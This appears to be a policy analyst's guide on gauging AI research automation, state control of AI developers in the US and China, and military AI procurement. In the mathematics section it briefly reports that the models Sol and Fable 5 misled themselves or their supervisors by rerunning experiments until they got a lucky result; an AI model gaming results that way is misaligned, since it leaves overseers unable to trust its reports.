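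Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have an even chance of finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold in a year. If that rate continued, models would have the same chance of finishing ten-week tasks by late 2027.

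The time-horizon trend is hard to apply to research. Long tasks are expensive to time, and the updated set includes some for which human working time is only estimated. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rising time horizon is good evidence that AI can do more of the engineering, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to build.

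### What developers publish about themselves

Developers now publish a good deal about their use of AI, but they choose their own measures. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, put AI's share of new code at 75 per cent or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also cite Anthropic's statement that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

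The share of code written by AI overstates how much AI speeds up research, because people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Automating 80 per cent of coding would make research five times as fast only if research consisted entirely of writing code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, likewise argues that an increase in code per researcher overstates the increase in research.

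OpenAI's disclosures are harder to reconcile. In July it reported that Sol had carried out the post-training (refinement after the main training) of a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder notes that the instructions were fairly vague, and Kirgis and colleagues add that the work saved researchers several weeks. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same month, places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as equivalent to giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Both statements could be true, since one successful project does not show that Sol can do such work every day. But the 81-page system card does not mention the project, so readers cannot check how OpenAI weighed it.

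The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index of many benchmarks.

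METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

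Staff surveys are a weaker indicator. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

### Mathematics and the forecasts

Results in mathematics suggest a much faster advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In that account, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model. METR cautions that such simple prompts can hide human expertise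 in choosing problems, training the model and checking the answer.

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check proofs, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. In AI research, by contrast, each attempt takes compute, the result is noisy, and a model can mislead itself or its supervisors by repeating an experiment until it gets lucky, as Sol and Fable 5 did. Epoch AI finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can also check answers automatically during training. Still, the mathematical results make it risky to assume that poor judgment will remain an obstacle for long, since AI has recently overcome other apparent limits within months.

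Forecasters disagree about how soon AI research will be fully automated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues from METR's findings that AI could be improving itself without human help within about a year, and notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies have commercial reasons to set ambitious dates, and a trend based on one company's uncertain doubling is a weak basis for predicting the next year. Analysts should take 2027 seriously as a possibility, but the failed research tests are a reason not to treat it as the expected date.

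### What reading should raise the alarm

The model warning list sets its alarm at four times the old pace, or a normal year's progress in three months. That is probably too late for a first warning. If an American developer moved at that pace and a Chinese rival did not speed up, a nine-month gap between them would reach 18 months after three months. Confirming a change of pace takes at least two model releases, so the gap could be that large before an analyst was sure.

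A first notice at twice the old pace would allow about nine months. METR's estimate for Anthropic has reached that level, though its range is wide and the figure for all developers has not. An analyst should respond by checking whether other American developers are accelerating, whether Chinese ones are keeping up, and whether either country's armed forces have access to the strongest models. The full alarm would require three further findings:

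- A developer keeps up four times the old pace for six months on unpublished tests, and extra compute does not explain it.
- Experts who do not know the author accept at least five of ten AI-written papers on unpublished research questions.
- The gap with the other country's best developer is growing. If both countries accelerate equally, AI will change faster, but neither gains a larger lead.

These numbers are illustrative, and no agreed threshold exists. Anthropic's policy refers to fitting two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year, while OpenAI compares AI with a human assistant. A company and its reviewer can also disagree about whether the same threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds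 it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Nobody knows which step in AI research will be the last obstacle to full automation, so a threshold based on code might trigger years too early, while one based on complete automation would trigger too late. Bodkin and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level of its published automation metrics it would limit its work. They also quote a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the real risk. METR (2026) adds that faster progress is "intrinsically a lagging metric", because outsiders can measure it only after a developer has built the better model.

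### How little is visible in China

Analysts can test the models that Chinese developers release and read the papers they publish. In August, for example, the company 衔远科技 and Tsinghua University released an open 35-billion-parameter model for automating AI research, according to 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026). A fourth-year undergraduate and a doctoral student led the project. The release shows that Chinese researchers are working on the problem, but analysts can learn little from it about what the largest developers do internally.

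There is no public Chinese equivalent of METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Outsiders lack reliable figures for how Chinese developers divide their compute, how their researchers spend their time or how much of the work AI leads. Job advertisements and staff profiles give a rough headcount, and listed companies publish their research spending, but headcount and spending are ambiguous measures of automation even for American companies.

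The pace at which released models improve is the best substitute for direct evidence, but distillation distorts it. If Chinese models began improving twice as fast, their developers might have automated research, or they might be copying American models that were themselves improving faster. To tell these apart, an analyst can look for new methods that no American developer has published and for gains in areas where American models are weak. Until such evidence appears, the analyst should record Chinese research automation as unknown rather than low. American companies publish far more about themselves, so treating a lack of Chinese disclosure as a lack of automation would make the American lead look larger than the evidence supports.

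## Judging state control of AI developers

The level of state involvement with an AI developer affects how soon armed forces can use the developer's best model. The scale below runs from ordinary purchases to a state takeover and gives illustrative estimates of the effect on military use.

| State involvement | Observable marks | Effect on time to military use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases | Published contracts on standard terms | Troops get the model after other customers, perhaps a year later |
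| Work on classified networks | Security clearances, job advertisements that require them | One to two years for a developer's first model, months for later ones |
| Government staff inside the company | Secondments, shared offices, regular visits by the same officials | Saves weeks or months of learning what the model can do |
| Priority access to unreleased models | Official briefings before a launch, reserved compute | Military testing can start before the public release |
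| Restrictions on staff travel and publication | Travel bans, held passports, a sudden drop in papers | Little direct effect, and research may slow |
| Direction of research | State targets, teams moved to military projects | A military version may come first, at the expense of general models |
| Takeover | State-appointed managers, requisitioned compute, customers cut off | Weeks for existing models, but later ones may be delayed if researchers leave |

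A state can take these steps in any order. It might restrict researchers' travel, for example, without asking for early access to their models. An analyst should therefore record each step separately instead of giving the company a single score.

Priority access has the most predictable effect. Suppose the armed forces need six months to test and approve a model, and its developer normally keeps a new model in-house for three months before release. Access from the start of those three months would cut the wait after release from six months to three. The alarm on the model warning list also belongs at this step, because it requires the armed forces to have priority access to a tenth of a frontier developer's compute. No public evidence shows that either the United States or China has gone that far.

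### The Pentagon's agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept later obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. The documents also show company engineers working closely with the armed forces. This resembles the third step in reverse, with the developers' staff helping the military instead of officials working inside the companies.

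The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The request gives the state some influence over a product, but large customers often ask for changes, so it is weak evidence that the state directs OpenAI's research.

Even willing partners needed a long time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance for top-secret work. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, only on 31 August 2026, 13 months after the agreements (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). If every new model took that long to reach troops, the delay would more than cancel the American lead of three to nine months over Chinese models. Later models should take less time, because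 the contracts and secure networks already exist.

### Anthropic's two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the company allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use.

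On 24 February Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, nevertheless wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

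Two courts then reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company due process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

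Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from having unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems posed a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges later in the majority worried at the May hearing that the model was unpredictable and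 a "black box". The third judge, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

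### Power to exclude and power to command

The dispute is evidence that state control is growing but has limits. Hegseth has required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract since January 2026, and Anthropic's losses show other developers that refusing can cost them business. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using them, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). This is stronger evidence of growing control than the designation, because the government decided who could use a commercial product.

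But Hegseth excluded Anthropic and did not carry out the threat to compel it. The government still wanted the company's best work. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before giving anyone outside the company access, and by mid-April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. The United States thus had early access to a powerful model even though its president had banned the developer from government work less than two months before.

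On this evidence, the US government has great power over developers as a customer and regulator, but has not shown that it can make one do military work against its will. An order forcing a developer to supply a model it had withheld would be much better evidence of growing control than another exclusion.

The dispute probably had little effect on the military balance. On 10 September, just after the 180-day deadline, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other developers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that users of the Maven targeting system preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he is responsible for the switch and has an interest in saying so. Because the Pentagon now has several suppliers, it can more easily replace one that refuses.

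### The Chinese visits and purchase notices

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the findings on the PLA, some of which are observations and others inferences from those observations.

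| Observation in the congressional report | Reasonable inference | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People associated with a PLA cyber unit visited the Beijing headquarters of the developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026 | The unit has a channel to the company, which the committees hold with "moderate confidence" | What the visitors discussed, and whether they saw unreleased models |
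| An October 2024 notice sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network | The PLA wanted a commercial model that it could adapt | Whether Zhipu helped |
| A January 2026 notice sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system | The PLA planned to develop command software with these models | Whether commanders use the software |
| A May 2026 request for comments named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for a network without internet access | The PLA wanted AI agents that work in isolation | Whether a purchase followed |
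| A notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" | The PLA wanted to practise AI-assisted hacking | Whether it has used DeepSeek in a real operation |

The purchase notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants but poor evidence that the state controls the developers. These models are open-weight, so anyone, including a PLA unit, can download and run them without the developer's help. Airbnb, for example, told the same investigators that it runs customized Qwen models for customer support and has not paid or made a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

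The visits are more troubling. The committees identified the visitors as people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, whose work is understood to include cyber espionage. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as an earlier version of Mythos. The visitors might have come for an ordinary sales demonstration or advice on defending networks, but a hacking unit would also have an obvious interest in this model.

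US forces can also download the model's published weights, so publication does not by itself favour China. The PLA would gain an advantage if Zhipu gave it a stronger version or let it start months earlier. An analyst should therefore check whether visits cluster before releases, and whether PLA cyber units begin using capabilities that the public models lack. Seyfferth (2026), in *Bloomberg*, relays a report that four Zhipu founders worked on a research project part-funded by an institute that Britain's security service, MI5, links to Chinese intelligence. This makes a connection somewhat more plausible, but the funding does not show that the institute directs the company.

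### Legal duties, state money and staff

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The country's 2023 generative AI rules also require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing content that endangers national security (Jamestown Foundation, *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*).

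These laws make it much harder for a Chinese developer to refuse the state as Anthropic did. But they apply to every company, so analysts cannot use them to tell which developers work with the PLA or when a relationship has become closer.

State funding varies more between companies. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. WireScreen (2026) traced the owners of five Chinese AI start-ups and found that each had a different mix of capital from founders, technology companies and the state. A company that depends on state money will find it hard to refuse the state's requests. Still, a city may invest mainly to create jobs and earn profits, so an analyst should look at who can appoint directors or veto decisions as well as at the size of the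 state's stake.

There is less evidence of controls on staff. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. Observers took this as a sign of a new official approach. However, the visit coincided with American accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot had misused Anthropic's models, which gave the companies their own reason to stay away.

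Formal controls may follow. According to RANE, Reuters reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering limits on exports of AI models, possibly including open-weight ones. Officials were also discussing whether to make leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. A ban on releasing the best models would be a much clearer sign of state control than a cancelled meeting. It would also stop foreign analysts from testing those models at a time when the PLA might have access to them and its rivals would not.

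### Borrowing from another country's developers

A military can use AI models from foreign developers as well as from its own country's. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). In *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry built intelligence tools with both US models, including Meta's and OpenAI's, and Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

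A Chinese developer's lack of military contracts is weak evidence that the PLA lacks good AI, because the PLA can download that developer's models or distil American ones. However, many of the systems in these papers and patents may never reach a military unit. American developers can also cut off users they detect distilling their models, so distillation is less dependable in wartime than a model the PLA already has on its own servers.

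### Whether close ties speed military use

China's leaders believe that closer cooperation with civilian companies will help the PLA match and eventually surpass the US military, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. American experience gives this belief some support. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly reached the National Security Agency within weeks of its announcement, and the company already had security clearance and experience with government customers.

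Close ties to a single developer can also cause delay. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, and replacing Claude took at least six months of work that could have gone into new uses. Access to a good model also doesn't guarantee that people can use it well. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, which could not run custom agents or connect to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but the obstacles were inside the government, so more control over developers would not have removed them.

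State direction of research could do more lasting harm. Officials who choose a developer's projects may move its best people away from the general models on which later military systems will depend, and researchers who cannot publish or travel may look for other work. Neither government is known to have taken over a frontier developer, so this harm is plausible but untested. For now, news that a government has early access to a model is a reason to shorten the estimated time to military use by a few months, provided that military networks can run the model. News of a takeover would justify shortening the estimate further for existing models, but might be a reason to expect the next models to arrive later.

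## Reading budgets, contracts and tenders

Even armed forces with early access to the best AI models have to buy the weapons and software that use them. These purchases leave records, because somebody has to approve the money and tell suppliers what to build. An analyst can use these records to follow an AI-native system for years before it reaches a battlefield.

### From announcement to upkeep

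| Stage | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Leaders want people to know about the system | Nobody has set aside money |
| Budget request | An armed service prefers it to other uses of the money | Legislators cut it |
| Appropriation | The money is available | The service spends it slowly or moves it elsewhere |
| Development contract | A supplier has agreed to build a prototype | The prototype fails or costs too much |
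| Production order | The buyer thinks the design is worth having in quantity | The factory runs late, or no second order follows |
| Delivery | Units have the system | They leave it in storage |
| Upkeep | Units use it enough to need repairs, updates and training | It fails against a capable enemy |

Later stages provide stronger evidence but shorter notice. A production order is often the best compromise, because it commits substantial money and may still come a year or more before units are ready. Software can skip some of the stages, because a supplier can install a much better model under an existing contract, without a new budget line or production order.

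China's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers. The parade showed that China had built the airframes or convincing models of them, but not that the jets could fly in formation or that the PLA had ordered any.

### Old programmes with new labels

A missile that steers by satellite and uses image recognition only to correct its aim would still work without AI, so it is not AI-native, whatever its budget line says. An analyst can check a label in several ways:

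- Find the same line in earlier budgets. If a $500 million drone programme becomes a $520 million "AI-enabled autonomy" programme, the increase is $20 million.
- Read what the supplier has to demonstrate. A requirement to find targets after the radio link fails is much better evidence than the word "intelligent" in a title.
- Look for money for training data, model updates and testing, which a system built around AI will need throughout its life.

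The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own total, $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, including those flown remotely by human pilots, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI-native weapons. Contract counts have a similar problem. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in federal AI contracts, but some of it may come from agencies relabeling work they already bought as AI.

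### The American money

On 23 November, almost eight weeks into fiscal year 2027, Congress had still not settled spending for the year. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected a total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). The Senate committee's bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion.

Much of the uncertainty concerns money that the administration hoped to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass a budget bill. *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that plans for ships, munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence relied on it. Coons now says there is no time left for such a bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular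 funding, but *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the committee cut the $17 billion request for Golden Dome. An analyst who had recorded the requests as spending would have to correct those entries.

By the committee's figures, $40.6 billion of the $47.2 billion in additional munitions funding is for long-term contracts for nine established missiles, such as Patriot and Tomahawk. Only $1.9 billion, or 4 per cent, is for new types, including low-cost cruise missiles. That percentage understates the new types' share of the weapons. If an established missile cost $3 million and a new one $300,000, the $1.9 billion would buy nearly half as many missiles as the $40.6 billion. The new types are not necessarily AI-native. Blackbeard, for example, is a hypersonic missile whose main attractions are speed and price.

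The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, are closer to being AI-native because they need autonomy software to do so. In 2024 the service chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes, and both designs flew in 2025. It planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026. The evidence to look for is an order that specifies the number of aircraft and their delivery dates.

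AI command software is further along. By May 2025, the Pentagon's contracts with Palantir for the Maven targeting system had reached about $1.3 billion, up 165 per cent in a year, according to Vision of Humanity. Such a figure is normally a ceiling on what the Pentagon may order, so actual spending may be much lower. Maven's heavy use in the campaign against Iran is better evidence of its importance to US forces than the size of the contract.

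### How long delivery takes

In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that major weapon programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average from formal start to first usable capability. At that pace, a programme that began today would deliver in late 2038. Systems already in production therefore matter far more to a warning list for 2030 than new programmes do, unless the new programmes use a faster acquisition route.

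Faster routes have a mixed record. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but reportedly fielded hundreds. Funding delays can slow new systems in particular, because when Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps money flowing at the old rate but generally forbids new programmes and faster production. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the armed forces spent all of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution for the first time.

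### How researchers mine Chinese tenders

China does not publish comparable budget lines, so researchers work from the notices that the PLA posts for suppliers. A tender or request says what a unit wants, and an award notice says who won the contract. In its 2025 study of award notices, CSET followed these steps:

1. Collect public notices and search them for Chinese terms such as "target recognition" and "swarm".
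2. Classify each notice twice, once with keywords in its title and once with a language model. If the two results disagree, a person decides.
3. Extract the winner, the other bidders and the price.
4. Look up the main suppliers' websites and company registrations, and credit subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. This reduced 439 repeat winners to 338.

The classification is both too broad and too narrow for finding AI-native weapons. The title keywords that count as AI include "server", "software" and "data", and the definition covers hardware that "may" incorporate AI. But the keyword "maintenance", or "drone" with "spare parts" or "battery", marks a notice as unrelated to AI. Such a notice can still be included if the language model classifies it differently and a person overrules the keywords. Even so, the method is likely to miss many upkeep purchases, which are among the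 best evidence that units use what they bought.

CSET calls a supplier a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not report state ownership, so a supplier that hides its state ownership would also count as nontraditional.

Nobody outside the Chinese system knows what share of notices the PLA never publishes. CSET's data exclude classified purchases, and its researchers note that success with a public contract can lead to invitation-only ones. A project could therefore disappear from the public record just as it moves from experiment to production. Changes in secrecy can also look like changes in buying. If the PLA bought the same amount every year but published 40 per cent of its notices instead of 50 per cent, an analyst counting notices would see a fall of a fifth.

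### Three studies from CSET

CSET has studied these records three times, beginning with *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). The latest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers requests related to command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

| Study | Sample | Period | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 contract notices | April to November 2020 | 273 suppliers, fewer than 8 per cent of them under US trade restrictions |
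| CSET (2025) | 2,857 award notices | 2023 and 2024 | State firms and defence institutes lead, but nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests | 2023 and 2024 | Mostly small budgets, deadlines often of three to six months, no major weapons |

The samples are not directly comparable, because the 2025 study classified notices partly with a language model that did not exist in 2020. The difference between about 43 notices a month in the first sample and 156 a month in the 2025 study's count for the last eight months of 2024 therefore does not by itself show that PLA purchases of AI have soared. One project can also produce several requests, and its award may never be made public, so the totals of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not mean that two thirds of the requests failed.

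A comparison within the 2025 study is safer. The number of AI-related awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. CSET reports a 16 per cent increase, but its own counts work out to 20 per cent. The awards' value rose by 12.5 per cent, to $183.2 million. Some awards have no stated price, but the 2,090 that do were worth $535.5 million in total, or about $256,000 each on average, which fits CSET's account of many small purchases.

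That is less than $270 million a year, a tiny part of China's military spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues had estimated that the PLA was already spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI in 2020, about six times as much. The gap shows how much any estimate of total spending depends on assumptions about purchases researchers cannot see.

*China's AI Arsenal* interprets the small purchases as a strategy. It argues that the PLA is experimenting quickly and cheaply with the AI it already has, and expects small gains to add up. Its claim that the PLA "is delivering" goes further than the evidence in the requests. According to Probasco and colleagues, the requests do not show whether suppliers produced anything that worked or whether units adopted it. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* likewise concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how widely the PLA uses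 AI.

Many small purchases could mean that the PLA is learning quickly, or that scattered units are trying out software nobody intends to buy in quantity. Repeat orders would help distinguish the two. The requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants. Many are for ways to find ships and submarines, which suggests that it hopes to weaken the US Navy's undersea advantage.

### Does constraint produce more useful weapons?

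Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western governments put compliance first, with long testing and legal review. Russia sends imperfect weapons to the front and improves them from combat experience. China, on Ruzic's account, combines commercial technology with fast state direction. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that other countries could copy only in part. Ruzic mainly argues that constraints forced Russia into choices that produce more useful weapons than Western abundance does.

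The chief example is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and has destroyed equipment worth millions. Its 77.7 per cent hit rate is a Russian claim, and a hit does not always destroy the target. Ruzic offers a hypothetical comparison in which a $30 million Reaper drone destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition destroys one target for a tenth as much. The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the Reaper destroyed 1,000 targets, the costs per target would be equal. If only three in ten munitions succeeded, each target destroyed would cost $100,000. The comparison also omits the cost of the Reaper's missiles and of the reconnaissance drone that finds targets for a Lancet.

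Even if the Lancet is excellent value, constraint may not be the reason. Russia is short of advanced parts, but it is also at war, so its engineers get constant reports of what fails. Ukraine's AI-guided Bumblebee drone helps to separate the two explanations. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded it, and a Russian intelligence report described its components as being of "the highest quality". It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. The Lancet also relies on smuggled Nvidia modules for autonomous targeting, so sanctions did not force its makers to do without advanced chips.

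Ruzic distinguishes a shortage of parts from pressure to deliver quickly, and says that only the pressure reliably helps. That version of the argument is more convincing, but it is close to the claim that fast feedback helps. China is a weak test because Ruzic infers how the Chinese system works from exercises and official writings rather than from PLA procurement records.

The claim that American procurement is slow is better supported. Ruzic's figure of five to ten years comes from a 2017 GAO report, and the newer GAO figure is longer, at 12 years. But that figure isn't comparable with the three to six months in Chinese tenders, because it covers the time to a usable weapon, while the Chinese figure usually covers the time from a signed contract to the end of a small project. A fairer comparison would measure how long each army takes to field a fix after its enemy finds a countermeasure.

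### Reading one tender

One request Probasco and colleagues describe was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. CSET has not published the buyer, price or deadline.

The request suggests only that, in 2023 or 2024, part of the PLA wanted to coordinate many aircraft far from their controllers. The distance also gives a clue about the equipment. Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low aircraft from a ground station. The maximum radio range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. To stay in contact at 200 miles (322 kilometres), an aircraft would have to fly at about 6,000 metres. The buyer therefore probably planned to use high-flying drones, or relays on other aircraft or satellites.

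The Taiwan Strait is only about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, so the system could coordinate drones over all of Taiwan. It could also serve a test range or a border patrol. The request does not show that the drones would carry weapons, that the software would choose targets, that the link would survive jamming, or that anyone built the system.

Suppose an analyst saw a 20 per cent chance that the PLA would have a working unit of this kind by 2030, and judged the request to be one and a half times as likely if the PLA would have one as if it would not. The request would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent. An award notice would raise the estimate a little more, and a large repeat order would raise it much further.

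The model warning list requires a follow-on order ten times the size of the trial. If the trial were an average Chinese AI contract, that order would be worth only $2.6 million, so it should also be large enough to equip a whole unit. Tenders for repairs, batteries and operator training for the same system would be stronger evidence, but the analyst would have to search for them separately from anything labelled AI.

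## Counting drones and munitions

To judge how long an army could fight, an analyst has to count the weapons it has and can replace, because tenders only show what it wants to buy. Drones are hard to count because the word covers machines with little in common.

### What to count

| Class | Typical range | Rough price | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
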